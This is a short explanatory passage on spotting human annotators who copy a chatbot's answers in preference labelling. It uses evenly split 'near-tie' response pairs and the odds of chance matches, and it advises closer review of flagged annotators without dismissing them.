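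Another way to look for copied choices is to use near-ties, which are pairs on which experts split evenly. An honest annotator should match a given chatbot's choice on about half of them. On 20 such pairs, an honest annotator has a 2% chance of matching it 15 times or more, while someone who copies its choice 90% of the time has a 99% chance. The two responses in each pair should be equally long, or honest annotators who prefer long responses will appear to be copying. Even then, about 20 in every 1,000 honest annotators would match that often by chance, so a high score justifies reviewing an annotator's work more closely but not dismissing them.
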